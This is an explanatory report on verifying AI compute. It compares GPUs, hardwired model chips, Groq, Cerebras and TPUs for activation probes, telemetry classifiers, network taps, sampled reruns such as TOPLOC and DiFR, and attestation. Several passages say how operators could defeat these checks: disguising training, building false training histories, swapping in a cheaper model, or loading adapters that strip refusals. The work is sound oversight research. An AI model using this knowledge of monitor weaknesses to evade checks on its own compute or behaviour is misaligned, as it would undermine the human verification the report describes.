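An inspector who knows which model is hardwired into a chip may still not know which models run elsewhere in the data centre. If AMD puts hardwired chips and GPUs in the same system, the GPUs can run any model that fits in their memory. An operator could show the inspector the hardwired chips but answer some requests with a different model on the GPUs.

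With a GPU, anyone who has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B can retrain all 8 billion of them. The owner of an HC1 can't change the base weights on the chip and can only add an adapter. This restriction means little for Llama, because Meta has published the weights and the owner can download and retrain them on other hardware. It would matter more for a model whose weights were secret.

A hardwired chip also can't run later models. GPUs sold today can run next year's more capable models, so a government that allows their sale has to consider models that don't exist yet. With an HC1, it only has to consider Llama 3.1 8B, possible adapters and the surrounding software. A large stock of these chips could produce a great deal of text but would not give its owner access to a more capable model.

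Every new hardwired model has to go through a chip factory, and few factories can make chips this advanced, so a government could also require a safety evaluation before a factory makes the photomasks for a model. It could not step in at this stage when a developer loads new weights onto GPUs the developer already owns. The rule would only help if hardwired chips replaced GPUs for capable models, since a developer whose model failed the evaluation could otherwise run it on GPUs.

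### What becomes harder to oversee

Nobody can repair a flaw in a model's weights once they are hardwired into a chip. Suppose researchers discover a type of prompt that makes a model give dangerous instructions. A developer that serves the model on GPUs can retrain it and replace the weights everywhere on the same day. Hardwired chips with a corrected model would take at least two months to produce by Taalas's own estimate, and owners would then have to replace their hardware. In the meantime, operators could filter prompts and answers or load an adapter that discourages the behaviour, but an operator who wanted the dangerous answers could leave out these safeguards.

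Developers therefore have a stronger reason to test a model thoroughly before manufacture. They would also need to test the version that will go on the chip. Rounding weights to 3 bits changes a model's behaviour, so a safety evaluation of the 16-bit original doesn't fully apply. Developers can easily avoid this problem by simulating the rounded weights on a GPU first.

A company that sells a hardwired chip also loses control of the model inside it. If the company runs the chips in its own data centre and sells only access, it can still refuse customers or shut the service down. Once it has sold the chips, it can't withdraw the model with a software update, unless each chip has a lock that stops it from running without regular permission. Taalas didn't mention such a lock in its announcement.

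Adapters weaken the claim that the model's identity is fixed. Two HC1s with the same base weights could behave differently, and an owner might use an adapter to remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Llama's weights are published, so the owner could train the adapter on GPUs and load it onto the chip. An inspector would therefore need to know both the chip and the adapter in use. A manufacturer could make the chip accept only adapters that the model's developer had cryptographically signed, though this would make the chip less useful to customers who wanted to adapt the model themselves.

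Anyone who has the chip has a working copy of the model, so theft of the hardware would be much more serious if the model is secret. A GPU's memory loses its contents without power, and the operator can encrypt the stored weights, but weights in mask ROM remain on the chip when the power is off. A thief could run the model without extracting them. The factory would also need protection, because the photomasks contain the same weights.

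A stolen chip is still easier to contain than a stolen file, which the thief can easily copy any number of times. To copy the weights from the chip into a file, the thief would have to remove the chip's layers and photograph the connections under a microscope, which would probably be very difficult for billions of weights. A larger model would have some protection because it is spread over several chips. The design for GPT-oss 120B uses 16, and the thief would need all of them.

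## What can be seen of a workload while it runs?

An operator who can change a chip's program can make it output a model's internal values. This takes seconds on a programmable GPU, but on a chip with a fixed schedule it can require recompiling the model. Outsiders usually have to rely on measurements such as power draw and network traffic. On NVIDIA GPUs, these are often enough to tell training from other work, but a classifier built for one kind of chip may fail on another.

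### Reading activations

Researchers study activations, the values that pass between a model's layers, to learn how the model works, and operators can use them to detect misuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers outputs 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 262 kilobytes per token, so a GPU producing 4,800 tokens a second would generate about 1.3 GB of activations a second. Few people need all of this data, so most record only one layer or a handful.

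On a GPU, a researcher can record the output of, say, layer 16 by adding a line of code and running the model again. Engineers often speed up a model by merging several operations into one program so that the intermediate values never go to main memory. To record one of those values, the researcher has to switch back to a slower version, which the same GPU can also run.

Cerebras users have to plan further ahead. They write in the company's own version of PyTorch. Golden and colleagues report that users must set up tensors in advance and use a construct called a step closure to avoid reading values too early. The values are available, but users must choose which ones to output before loading the program onto the wafer.

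Groq's chips run on a fixed schedule, so adding an output probably requires a new build. A build can take more than an hour, so a researcher would do better to request every layer of interest at once than to choose each layer after looking at the previous one.

The owner of a hardwired model chip can read only the values that its designers routed off the chip. Taalas's HC1 must already send some activations to programmable circuits, because its low-rank adapters calculate a correction from each layer's input. Those circuits could probably do simple misuse detection too, if the chip let the owner read the result. Otherwise, the operator could rerun prompts on a GPU, using a copy of the model with the same rounded weights. That would be enough for research or for checking a sample of the traffic, but rerunning every prompt would cancel much of the chip's savings.

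### Activation probes in deployed models

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives a prompt of n tokens the score

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) ÷ n

where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j at one layer, and w is a list of weights that the developer has learned from labelled examples. Each w·xⱼ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. If the score is above a threshold, the operator can refuse the request or check it more carefully.

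*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and tested on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every prompt, which can double the computation if that model is as capable as the first. A probe needs far less because the main model has already calculated the activations it reads. With a model like Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe would add 4,096 multiply-accumulates per token to the model's own 8 billion.

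The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system used the probe's result when the score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging across tokens hides a harmful paragraph in a very long document. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts with designs that use the highest-scoring tokens instead, but their methods did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts until one got through.

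Google now uses misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. It probably runs much of Gemini on its own TPUs, so probes probably already work on specialised chips. These chips can do the arithmetic, because a probe consists mostly of multiply-accumulates, and the compiler can include the probe in the model's program.

A specialised chip is a small inconvenience for an operator who knows which values to monitor. It is a bigger problem for researchers who are still looking for the right values, because they may have to recompile each time they want to monitor different ones.

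### Classifying a workload from outside

A regulator or outside auditor may not be allowed to see a model's activations, because activations can reveal private prompts and details of a secret model. Telemetry, such as measurements of power, utilisation and network traffic, reveals much less. Workload classification uses these measurements to infer whether a cluster is training a model, serving one or doing something else.

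Training differs physically from inference. After the model has calculated its output, training adds a backward pass to work out the weight changes, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as calculating the output. In a large cluster, the chips also exchange results in every round of training, and they draw less power while they do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists further signs of a very large training run, such as the number of chips, steady use near their peak rate and particular patterns of communication.

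The broadest test so far comes from Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres:

| Type of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | Image networks, language models of up to 70 billion weights |
| Inference | 352 | Chat models, speech recognition, image generation |
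| Other | 185 | Physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle GPUs |

In one study, researchers recorded nine measurements every second from NVIDIA's standard software: power, temperature, processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host server. They used a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to classify each 30-second stretch as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs that had not been used to build it.

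The classifier caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal in a data centre that does little training. If 100 out of 10,000 stretches of activity are training, the classifier would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 303 of the others, so about three out of four alarms would be false. A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row, but that helps less if the same harmless job keeps triggering them.

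These readings come from software the operator controls, so an outside monitor may prefer its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the GPU's power dips briefly because memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic does.

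A meter on a building's power supply is much easier to install than a sensor on every GPU, which would be expensive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for signs of training in a whole building's power draw. A large training run alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at that rate. The rate drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, and their method tracks the drift. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

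When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without such a run. A day has 288 such periods, so a data centre that only served models would set off about three false alarms a day. These results come from simulated power data and may not hold in a real data centre, where cooling and many unrelated jobs share the same power supply.

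Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a power meter alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which detects a regular cycle, would also respond to any other job with a similar cycle. An operator may also try to disguise training as other work, and some attempts in these studies greatly reduced the detection rate.

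### Differences between chips

All of these measurements were made on NVIDIA GPUs or in simulation. Other chips provide different telemetry. Golden and colleagues listed what they could measure on each of their eight platforms:

| Measurement | NVIDIA A100, H100 | AMD MI300X | Cerebras | SambaNova | Groq | Gaudi | TPU v5e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total response time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
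| Time per operation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Temperature | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use of arithmetic units | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Memory in use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use of memory bandwidth | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of memory copies | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
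| Traffic to the host (PCIe) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Other input and output | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The GPUs provide eight of the ten and Cerebras only three. Specialised chips don't all have poor telemetry, though. Groq provides seven, partly because its compiler works out much of the chip's activity in advance. (The paper is inconsistent about Gaudi, since its text says the time per operation is available.)

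Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could not run on a Cerebras system without major changes. Apart from clock speeds, which the table leaves out, it uses readings of power, temperature, utilisation, memory and host traffic, but Cerebras provides only power and the use of its arithmetic units. NVIDIA and Cerebras also define utilisation differently, with NVIDIA's figure referring to processor blocks and Cerebras's to arithmetic operations. Across the platforms, the time between readings ranged from a millisecond to ten minutes, and readings ten minutes apart could not reveal a pattern that repeats every second.

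Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The table reflects the vendors' tools and the researchers' access. The researchers could not measure how much power their rented TPU used, but Google presumably can. A regulator could require vendors to provide the missing measurements or attach its own meters.

It would be harder to make different chips behave alike. Golden and colleagues also measured power during the two phases of inference with Llama 3.1 8B. Prefill took 75 to 100% of rated power on every platform for which they had measurements. Decode varied much more:

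| Platform | Idle, share of rated power | Decode, share of rated power |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 and H100 | 20% | 50–60% |
| Gaudi | 30% | 45–60% |
| AMD MI300X | 20% | 80% |
| SambaNova SN-30 | 40% | 75% |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 80% | 100% |

An H100 rated at 700 watts would draw about 140 watts when idle, 350 to 420 during decode and 525 or more during prefill, so even a simple meter could distinguish the three states. A Cerebras system rated at 15 kilowatts would draw about 12 kilowatts when idle and 15 during both decode and prefill, so average power would show only whether it was busy. A faster meter might still detect differences within each phase, but the researchers read Cerebras's power from units in the rack, which may smooth out those differences.

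These differences don't depend simply on whether a chip is general-purpose or specialised. The MI300X is a GPU, but during decode it behaves more like SambaNova's chip than like NVIDIA's GPUs. Each design needs its own measurements, because a rule that treated anything below 60% of rated power as decode or idle would work on an H100 but misclassify decode on the MI300X.

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a classifier transfers between GPUs. When they fitted it to data from a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs was often below 50%, which is worse than chance. When they fitted it to one data-centre GPU and tested it on another, its accuracy was consistently above 90%. When they fitted it to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was at least 99%. So a regulator with varied data could probably monitor a new NVIDIA GPU without building a new classifier. But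 NVIDIA made all nine models, so the result is weak evidence about a TPU or a Cerebras wafer.

Classifiers can fail even on the same type of chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to new recordings from an H200. One labelled every recording of prefill as training, while the other did so for only 2.4% of them. Prefill is easy to confuse with training because both keep the arithmetic units busy. The new recordings came from a much smaller language model and used different measurement settings, so it isn't clear which difference caused the failure. An inspector could not have known in advance which classifier to trust.

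### Fewer possible uses

A monitor can learn what permitted workloads look like and flag anything else, so it doesn't have to recognise every forbidden workload. This approach is easier if few workloads are permitted.

Kimpson tested this approach on one H200 with a model of 168 million weights. The declared workloads were prefill, decode and idling. His detector learned only from recordings of these three, with no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the training in the test. Its false-alarm rate for each five-second stretch was 0.6% for decode and 0.1% for idling. When it ran as a continuous monitor, which required alarms in three of five overlapping stretches, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

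The list of permitted workloads must be complete. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings used to fit the detector, it flagged all prefill. One short recording isn't enough either, since a detector fitted to about four minutes of decode from a single day flagged 29% of decode from other days. An alarm shows only that something undeclared ran, which might be training or a harmless simulation.

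A cloud company that rents GPUs to thousands of customers would therefore have great difficulty with this method, because it would need recordings of every kind of job its customers run, and the list would change constantly. A hardwired model chip is close to the ideal case. It can be idle, process a prompt or generate an answer, always with the same base model. An inspector could record all three states in an afternoon and repeat the recordings on a few other days. Adapters and different prompt lengths would add some variation.

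Chips with a fixed schedule may have a similar advantage. A Groq chip's power draw should follow much the same pattern every time it runs the same program. Groq's tools can also estimate power from the compiler's output. An inspector might compare that estimate with a meter reading and investigate any large difference. This needs testing, because the energy a circuit uses also depends on the numbers it processes.

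The advantage depends on how limited the chip is, and many specialised chips are still flexible. Google's TPU 8i and Cerebras's systems, for example, can train models as well as serve them. An inspector of either would face the same question as with a GPU, but with less published data to help answer it.

Even if a classifier correctly identifies from telemetry that a chip is serving a model, it can't tell whether the model is answering homework questions or helping somebody plan a cyberattack. On a hardwired chip, the inspector already knows that the work is inference, so the classifier would mostly measure how busy the chip is.

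### Network taps

A network tap is a device on a cable that records the traffic passing through. It can reveal more than measurements of power use, because it captures the data that machines exchange as well as the amount and timing. For example, traffic can help distinguish training a model from serving it to users. In training, groups of chips often work on different examples and must combine their proposed weight changes at every step, while separate copies of a model that serve different users have little reason to exchange data.

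The amount of traffic inside a single server is less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that both training and inference split work among the chips in a server, so heavy traffic there may not distinguish them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares two places for taps. A tap on an individual chip's links would record the most, but these links are hard to tap because they carry terabytes a second and often use proprietary technology. Memory links are even harder to tap because the memory sits in the same package as the processor. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to modify, but a tap there misses everything that happens within a server.

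A single tap recording 100 gigabytes a second would collect over 8,600 terabytes a day, which is too much to store, so it would have to keep random samples. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the operator has to release keys to a secure facility or turn the encryption off. The operator also needs assurance that the tap isn't a spying device, so Baker and colleagues suggest designs that both sides can inspect.

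The hardest part is the analysis. The inspector would have to show from samples of data and program code that the cluster ran the declared workload and nothing else. One approach is to predict the traffic's contents from the declared program and look for differences. The other is to reconstruct the program from the traffic. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. They also suggest rerunning some of the recorded calculations as a check.

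A tap at the edge of the data centre has a simpler task. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed one but not yet built it. It would work as follows:

1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway calculates a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
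3. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work.

The number of checks doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. If a fraction p of the records is false, then k random checks find at least one of them with probability

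1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Unlike power classifiers, this design works the same way for GPUs, TPUs or any other chip. However, it can't directly detect a hidden job inside the data centre. It is meant to stop the results from leaving unnoticed, and it relies on physical monitoring to ensure there is no other way out. Cankaya and colleagues leave taps between the chips to later work.

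How much those internal taps could record would depend heavily on the type of chip. When a large model runs on hundreds of Groq chips, its intermediate values constantly cross the links between them, as they do between NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs and LPX chips. A tap on these links could record much of the calculation, if engineers could build one fast enough. A model that fits on one Cerebras wafer keeps these values on the silicon, where nobody can attach a tap. A single HC1 would expose even less, since little apart from prompts, answers and adapters needs to enter or leave the chip.

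## Can a claimed computation be checked afterwards?

A checker can often verify a claimed computation by rerunning a random sample of the computations in the operator's records and comparing the results. In published tests on NVIDIA GPUs, this method detected a swapped model even when the checker used a different type of GPU. A chip with a fixed schedule should make the comparison exact, but only if the checker has the same chip and compiler. Many chips can also sign a statement about the software they have loaded, though this reveals little about the software's purpose.

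### Rerunning a sample of the records

The operator keeps a record of the inputs, weights and outputs of each computation and gives the checker a hash of each record, as in the gateway design for network traffic. The checker then picks some records at random and repeats the computations they describe.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the first full plan for doing this with large training runs. Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, so the operator saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the training data in order, the settings and the random seed (the starting value for the random number generator). The checker loads one set of saved weights, repeats the training steps up to the next set, and accepts this segment if

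‖W − W′‖ < ε

W is the list of weights in the record, and W′ is the list from the rerun. The bars stand for the distance between the two lists, and ε is a small allowance for rounding.

Suppose that m segments are false and the checker reruns each segment with probability q. The chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

| Share of segments rerun | 1 false segment | 10 false segments | 100 false segments |
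|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

A forbidden run that lasted for weeks would probably leave many false segments, so rerunning 5% of segments would be more than enough to catch it. But a few steps of fine-tuning on harmful data might fit into a single segment, which the checker would miss 19 times out of 20. The formula assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If a rerun does so only half the time, the checker has to rerun twice as many segments for the same chance of catching the run.

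Rerunning 5% of the segments adds about 5% to the computing required, and each saved copy of the weights can take up terabytes. Shavit expects companies to accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one.

A rerun shows that the recorded data could have produced the weights, but not that it did. An operator might construct a false history that ends at the same weights, and researchers have fooled earlier versions of the method this way. One defence is to make the operator commit to the data and settings before training starts, when nobody knows which weights will result. This defence is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model often generates its own data during training.

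The operator might also leave work out of the records, though telemetry could reveal some of it. Shavit's plan instead has the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, save a hash of the weights in memory at random moments. The operator must then produce a training record that accounts for every hash an inspector finds.

Checking inference takes less processor time than checking training, because a checker who already has the answer can process it together with the prompt in one prefill instead of decoding it again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of decode. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of computers that the organisers did not control, and reports checks up to 100 times as fast as generation. Its checkers could also sample the work at random, with rewards for valid batches and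 penalties for invalid ones.

A cryptographic proof could in principle remove the need for reruns, because the checker would only have to verify the proof. Producing one is far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B, so a proof for a 500-token answer would take about 15 days. Ansari rates cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms for governing AI hardware.

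### Why two honest runs can differ

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

Adding the fours to 1,000 one at a time loses both, because the chip rounds 1,004 to 1,000 each time. Adding the fours to each other first gives 8, and the chip then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

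Real chips usually keep more digits in their running totals, but a language model does billions of additions per token and the differences build up. When two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later tokens depend on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same prompt, even though it always took the most likely token, without any deliberate randomness.

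Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish and add their results is mostly not why inference outputs vary, though it is a common explanation. Language model inference rarely uses operations whose result depends on which core finishes first. When the lab's engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

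The variation comes from the number of requests the server handles together. Each core can calculate whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but when it is small the software may split each sum among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so the same prompt can get a different answer a minute later. Thinking Machines Lab notes that services on CPUs and TPUs have the same problem.

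The company's solution is software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, and it has published code for this (Willison, 2025). This probably makes the software somewhat slower, because the fastest way to divide up a sum depends on the batch size. If the model, software and type of chip also stay the same, the checker can require an exact match.

Training is harder to repeat because one common step in the backward pass for attention often adds results in whatever order the cores finish. Thinking Machines Lab mentions a version that avoids this but needs 40% more arithmetic.

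Exact matching can also fail when the checker uses a different type of GPU or library version, or splits the model across four chips instead of one. Each of these differences can change the order of additions, which changes how the results are rounded.

### Checks that allow for rounding

Two methods from 2025 accept small differences and try to separate them from real changes.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the activations of a model's last layer. Rounding affects large values less than small ones, so for every 32 tokens the operator records only the 128 largest values and their positions. A polynomial encodes both in 258 bytes, whereas all the activations would take 262 kilobytes. The checker recalculates the activations and counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its order of magnitude. The record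 fails if there are more than 38 mismatches. It can also fail because of smaller differences in the digits, which have separate limits.

They tested three models with roughly 7 to 10 billion weights on two NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the consumer RTX 4090, and compared three versions of the attention software. They used a fourth, larger model only in the tests for swapped models.

| What differed between operator and checker | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
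|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | at most 20 |
| Attention software | at most 28 |
| Hidden instructions added to the prompt | at least 67 |
| The model | at least 125 |

Changing the GPU made little difference, since the worst case with identical GPUs was also 20. There were no false alarms and no missed changes, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after seeing the errors in these same experiments, so the results might be worse on new data.

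The changes tested were also fairly large, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that light fine-tuning is much harder to detect. Light fine-tuning, such as with an adapter, can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. An operator could also have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the text through the declared model to get valid activations.

Karvonen and colleagues close this last gap with a method called Token-DiFR, which checks how the model selected each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Most serving software then adds random noise to the scores and takes the highest. If the checker knows the random seed, it can recreate the noise and calculate

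gap = highest score with noise − claimed token's score with noise

The gap is zero when the claimed token is the one the checker would have selected, which happened for over 98% of tokens. Rounding differences occasionally produce a small gap, while a different model or setting produces larger or more frequent gaps. A single token is weak evidence, so the checker averages the gaps over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

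The tests used three models with 8 to 30 billion weights and about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups. With Llama 3.1 8B, about 300 tokens were enough to detect that an operator had secretly reduced the weights to 4 bits. Detecting a subtler change, in which only the key-value cache was stored in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Results for the two smaller models were almost as good when the honest examples came from a mixture of A100 and H200 GPUs.

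The 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was harder to check. Its results varied more between GPUs, even in honest runs. With mixed hardware, the standard score missed two small faults: a slight increase in randomness and a bug that affected 1% of tokens. It detected both when the operator and checker used the same type of GPU and the same software. Giving more weight to rare large gaps also helped with mixed hardware.

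A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations instead of tokens. It needs fewer tokens, but the operator has to send extra data. The table shows how much extra data it needs to detect the 8-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Reliability is measured at a false-alarm rate below 1%, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance while 1 is perfect.

| Reliability | Same GPU type, bytes per token | A100 checked on an H200, bytes per token |
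|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 7.3 |
| 0.9999 | 0.38 | 30 |

At the highest reliability, changing the type of GPU multiplies the data by 80, but thirty bytes per token is still too little to be a practical obstacle. Both chips come from NVIDIA, however, and ran the same serving software. Neither method's tests include a TPU, a Groq chip or any other specialised platform, where differences between honest runs could be much larger.

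Changing the software can affect results as much as changing the hardware. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same H200 with a different software library, the results differed about as much as if the operator had reduced the cache's precision to 8 bits. They left these runs out of their main set of honest examples. An inspector would also have to decide whether to accept such differences as honest, and an operator could hide a real change within a generous allowance.

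### What a fixed schedule changes

Groq's chips follow a fixed schedule, so running the same compiled program on the same inputs should give exactly the same output each time. A checker could then treat a single mismatched bit as a sign of a fault or a false claim. This reasoning is based on the chip's design and still needs an independent test.

The advantage over a GPU is limited for inference, because a GPU already gives identical results if the checker repeats the same batch with the same software. The operator of a Groq system would also have to record which compiled program handled each request, because a program compiled for another batch size may add numbers in a different order. Static scheduling should help more with training, where a GPU can give different results even for identical batches, but Groq designed its chips for inference.

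Number formats may matter as much as scheduling. Adding integers gives the same total in any order if the total doesn't exceed the largest number the chip can store. Google's first TPU multiplied 8-bit integers, so other processors could have reproduced that part of its work exactly. Floating-point numbers have since replaced integers in much of AI, partly because they cover a wider range of values.

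The checker needs the same kind of chip as the operator to get exact matches. In Shavit's plan, the two share a cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection, so that secret data can't leak. Shavit warns that keeping such a cluster compatible with the operator's chips could be difficult. GPUs are widely available, and a few would often be enough, but a Groq system might need hundreds of chips for one large model, plus the exact compiler version the operator used.

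Taalas's HC1 is simpler in this respect, since one chip contains the whole model. A checker with a second HC1 could rerun the computation behind any answer if the operator also supplied the adapter and settings.

A checker without a matching chip could simulate one on ordinary processors. The simulation would be slow, but that is acceptable if the checker reruns only a small sample. It would have to copy the chip's rounding rules exactly, and the manufacturer might not want to publish them.

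These problems multiply in a mixed fleet. An operator with three types of chip, four models and five compiler versions could need up to 60 reference set-ups. An exact rerun of work divided between NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs and LPX chips would need both. The checker can instead use one reference chip with a tolerant method, but must then measure the normal differences for every type of chip in the fleet.

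### When the compiler is wrong

Anthropic serves its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. A routing error sent requests to the wrong servers, and a wrong setting on TPU servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third fault involved the TPU compiler and shows that a chip can run the declared model and still give wrong outputs.

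The error came from a mismatch in number formats. Claude's software calculated next-token probabilities in 16 bits, but the part of the TPU that processed them ran natively in 32. To save time, the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits and left others in 16. Two steps that should have identified the same token as most likely could then identify different ones, and the software sometimes dropped the most likely token from consideration. Anthropic's engineers added a workaround in December 2024.

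In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It could also depend on which operations ran before or after, or whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on CPUs.

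Anthropic's usual evaluations did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. A token-by-token comparison with a correct reference might have found it sooner. Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on a similar simulated bug, in which 1% of the time the software picked a token at random from the most likely ones. Token-DiFR detected the bug in Llama 3.1 8B from a modest number of tokens.

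A checker with the same TPUs, compiler and batch sizes could have reproduced the error exactly and found nothing wrong, while a checker with GPUs would have seen a mismatch. An exact match therefore shows that the operator ran the declared program, but the compiled program may still be faulty. A checker could use matching hardware to test the operator's honesty and a different chip to look for compiler errors. A checker that used only a different chip might mistake an honest operator's compiler error for cheating.

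Each additional type of chip adds another compiler, which can have its own errors. Anthropic reports that the faults in this case produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made them harder to diagnose. This one case doesn't show that specialised chips have more compiler errors than GPUs.

### Attestation and confidential computing

Reruns check the results of a computation. Attestation instead provides evidence about the chip and the software on it:

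1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and publishes the means to verify its signatures.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of the software it loads.
3. The checker sends a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old reply.
4. The chip signs the number together with the hash.
5. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.

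If the key is still secret, this shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular piece of software, but it may not show what the software is being used for. A general training program has the same hash whether its user is training a medical model or one that writes computer viruses. Including the weights and data in the hash identifies them, but somebody still has to examine them to find out what they do.

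An attestation reveals more on a less flexible chip. The hash of a program compiled for Groq's chips would cover a particular model's structure, while a hash of GPU serving software would not identify the model, because the same software can run thousands of them. On a chip with a hardwired model, only the adapter and surrounding software would need hashes.

Confidential computing combines attestation with encryption. The hardware encrypts data before it leaves a protected area, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. A hospital could process patient records on a rented GPU without showing them to the cloud company, and a developer could place a secret model in somebody else's data centre.

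Hiding data during a computation can help or hinder oversight. Two rival companies could let an approved program examine both their models and report only whether each complied with a rule. But encryption that hides patient records from a cloud company would also hide a customer's cyberattack, unless the approved program checks for misuse.

Chips differ in how much of this they support. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that GPUs had confidential computing but could not yet use it for jobs spread across several GPUs, which excluded most large models. NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would remove this limit, and newer GPUs have come out since, so the limit may be gone. Amazon was developing network cards to encrypt all traffic between its servers.

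There is less public evidence for other chips. According to Shavit, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD had agreed by 2023 to adopt Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that verifies its firmware. Caliptra can support attestation on TPUs and Microsoft's chips as well as GPUs, but it doesn't by itself keep a workload secret from the machine's owner. Shavit's list doesn't include Cerebras, Groq or Taalas. Their chips may have similar features, but someone inspecting a fleet of different chips would have to confirm this for each type.

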